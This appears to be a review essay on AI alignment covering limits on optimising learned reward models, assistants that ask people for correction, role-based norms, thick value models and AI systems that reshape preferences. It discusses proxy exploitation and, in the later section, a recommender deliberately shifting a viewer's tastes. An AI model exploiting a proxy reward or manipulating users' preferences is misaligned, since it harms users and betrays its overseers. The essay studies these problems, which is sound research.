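The number of comparisons limits how good an answer we can find. Suppose we are looking for the best answer among millions. If an answer appears in no comparison, we have no reason to think it better than average. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, so we can do no better than find the best of those. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the ceiling is about 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and about 5.4σ with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%.

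Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula's shape on language models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 questions, and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They conclude that engineers should let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Less optimisation would miss possible improvements, and more would risk making the answers worse.

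These results support Worley's claim that a system can't keep improving by optimising a learned measure harder. But the remedy is to limit optimisation, which engineers can do without any theory of preferences, although this also limits how much the AI can improve on the system it started from. Both experiments used a gold model that gave every answer one definite score, so they didn't test what happens when people's preferences are inconsistent or their judgements are biased to begin with.

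A formal theory of preferences would face the same problem, because it would also be a proxy unless it was exactly right. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and others that, except in trivial cases, a proxy is impossible to exploit only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward. A theory that was almost right about Ana's preferences would fail this test.

Worley hopes to narrow the gap by modelling the processes that produce values. He suggests in his agenda that these come down to valence, the felt goodness or badness of things, which he thinks reflects how well the brain is minimising its prediction errors. Shah doubted that the processes would be easier to model than the values themselves, since he finds it much easier to model people than evolution. A narrower gap would allow more optimisation before the true score fell. That is a reason to want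 accurate measures, but it favours formal ones only if they turn out to be more accurate than learned ones.

### Can correction take the place of a theory?

An AI might not need the right account of people's preferences in advance if it stays uncertain and lets people correct it. Suppose an assistant orders Ana's groceries and has to decide whether to include doughnuts. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If the assistant asks her first, it always makes the right choice, but the question annoys her, so the result is worth 0.9. If it is 79% sure that she wants no doughnuts, leaving them out without asking is worth 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58 on average, so it should ask. It should act without asking only if it is more than 95% sure.

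The assistant does well here without knowing whether Ana's plans outrank her impulses. It does use some formalism, since it needs a probability and a rough idea of the stakes. Its uncertainty protects her only if the explanations it considers include the right one. If it assumed that Ana makes only random slips, as the observer who watched her for five Fridays did, it would order doughnuts without asking.

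The main danger of a confident but wrong formalism is that it removes Ana's chances to correct its wrong answers. A neural network can also be overconfident, so this objection doesn't apply only to formal theories. But designers who believe they have found the correct theory have a reason to let the AI stop asking.

Engineers could use several models instead of one and have the AI consult a person when the models disagree. According to Aouad and colleagues, combining models and using deliberately pessimistic scores can reduce the harm from over-optimisation. These methods help less if all the models learned from the same people and share the same mistakes. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that when someone's preference is unclear or undefined, the AI should preserve her ability to decide for herself, even if this satisfies her preferences less well. This rule works for groceries,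 but its implications are less clear when Ana asks the assistant to refuse her future requests for doughnuts.

Deferring to people doesn't help when nobody can answer, as with an unconscious patient. Telling an AI to affect the world as little as possible when it is unsure doesn't help either. Everything it does has countless effects, most of which nobody cares about, so it has to distinguish the ones that matter. Armstrong argues that doing so requires at least part of human values, though not all of them.

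Keeping AI to narrow tasks avoids more of these problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a reward function is reasonable for tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, as a driver might trade time against fuel. This is a good reply for route planners, but it does little to address general assistants, which the same person might ask about a route, a divorce and a dying parent.

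For more general systems, the reply depends on whether people can keep correcting an AI that understands more than they do. Amplified oversight is meant to make this possible, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves open what form people's involvement should take. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Worley's agenda, thought that people could let an AI discover the structure of human values even if they couldn't verify its answer, as long as they trusted the process. Worley replied that people can't build a process they can trust unless they understand enough about values. He didn't say how much is enough, and the two sides now disagree mostly about that. A system may need only a few assumptions about when people judge well if people can check its work, but it would need much more if they can't.

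### Standards for a role

So far, both sides have assumed that an aligned AI should act on people's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, observes that researchers often don't specify what they mean by human values. Preferences may have become the usual target partly because they are easy to collect and put into a formula.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should instead meet the normative standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. One reason is that a person's preferences change and conflict from one context to another, so it is unclear what matching them would mean. Another is that preferences can be bad. A good human assistant wouldn't help her employer stalk someone, however much he wanted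 to.

The talk *Alignment is social* makes a similar argument based on how human societies work. Societies classify some behaviour as acceptable and some as not, through formal and informal institutions, and people adjust to the classification. This gets people to behave acceptably without giving them all the same preferences. The talk recommends building AI systems that can recognise such norms, training them to justify their actions in debate, and having juries oversee their behaviour.

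A classification contains much less information than a ranking. If an assistant has ten possible replies, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to divide them into acceptable and unacceptable, but over 3.6 million ways to rank them from best to worst. People can therefore agree on a classification while disagreeing about the ranking. But a classification doesn't tell the assistant which acceptable reply to give. A good assistant would give the most helpful one, which requires working out what the user wants. The assistant therefore still has to infer preferences, even though they are no longer the final standard.

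Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want to use formal methods. To represent people who can't rank all their options, they suggest partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked, or utilities with several components. For preferences about sequences of events, they suggest "reward machines", which keep track of what has happened so far. Such a machine could reward an assistant for reminding Ana about a dentist's appointment once, and penalise the fourth reminder. They would also model people as making good use of limited time and attention, instead of adding known biases to a model one at a time. They argue that an AI can have preferences that are coherent within its own task without an overall utility function.

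So this position uses more kinds of formalism than the usual one, but relies less on each. None of these tools defines a good assistant. That definition comes from negotiation, which has problems of its own. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' rules. She warns that asking communities to work out their own standards puts the burden on them, and may favour those that already have good ways of deciding things together.

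### Thick models of value

Some researchers want to keep people's values as the target but describe them in more detail. In his 2024 talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord pointed out that words like "freedom" are too vague to guide an AI. Two people may mean entirely different things by "freedom", and it is unclear when the word applies. His example was an instruction telling the language model Claude to choose the response that most supports freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood.

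Li describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues (2025) to use "thick" models of value, which include a justification. A thick model of Ana's preference might record that she values having energy in the afternoon, that sugary snacks make her tired, and that this doesn't apply to cake at her sister's birthday. An assistant could use this to work out what she would think of free croissants, and could also notice if the justification was missing. Edelman and colleagues worry that an AI aligned with thin values may serve wants that come from manipulation, addiction or unequal power, because such wants look the same as any others in a list of rankings.

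A thick model needs a definite structure, with separate places for what a person values, when it applies and why, and a rule for deciding which justifications are good enough. But the entries would be in ordinary language that a person or a language model would have to interpret, so nobody would have to define a word like "energy" mathematically. The formal part would resemble a questionnaire, and most of the knowledge about people would stay tacit.

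This would make mistakes easier to find but wouldn't prevent them. Ana could read the entry and say that she is really worried about her teeth. But people are good at producing reasons for what they already want, and someone addicted to gambling might explain at length that he values excitement and the company of friends. The model would need a way to tell his justification from Ana's, so we would still have to decide what counts as a mistake.

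### Preferences that the AI helps to form

A more radical difficulty is that AI systems change what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give the example of a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan over a weekend of YouTube recommendations. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that are means to something else, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. All four can change, and people form them partly through what they do and the tools they use.

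Suppose a viewer gets 5 units of satisfaction from a documentary and 3 from a short clip, and that every clip she watches raises her taste for clips by 0.5. After five clips, a sixth is worth 5.5 to her. A system that satisfies her current preferences should now show her clips for the rest of the evening. A system that plans further ahead might deliberately show her the first five, because she will end up more satisfied. By her original preferences, though, each clip is still worth only 3. Even with an accurate utility function for every moment of the evening, we would still have to decide which one the system should use.

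Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a problem of control, in which the AI's actions affect both the world and the person. In a simplified notation, w is the state of the world, v is the state of the person's preferences, and a is what the AI does:

wₜ₊₁ = f(wₜ, vₜ, aₜ)

vₜ₊₁ = g(vₜ, wₜ, aₜ)

A conventional approach holds v fixed and tries to learn it. This one also has to learn g, which describes how people's preferences respond to what the AI does, and it needs a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, that people endorse on reflection, that rest on accurate beliefs, and that leave people safe from manipulation and more able to act for themselves.

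This approach requires more formal theory than any of the others, in the area where psychology has least to offer. Researchers can measure whether people choose differently after a week of recommendations. It is much harder to express in an equation whether a new fan has discovered something she loves or has wasted a weekend on what a recommender system showed her. Her friends would have an opinion, and her own might differ between that Sunday night and a year later.
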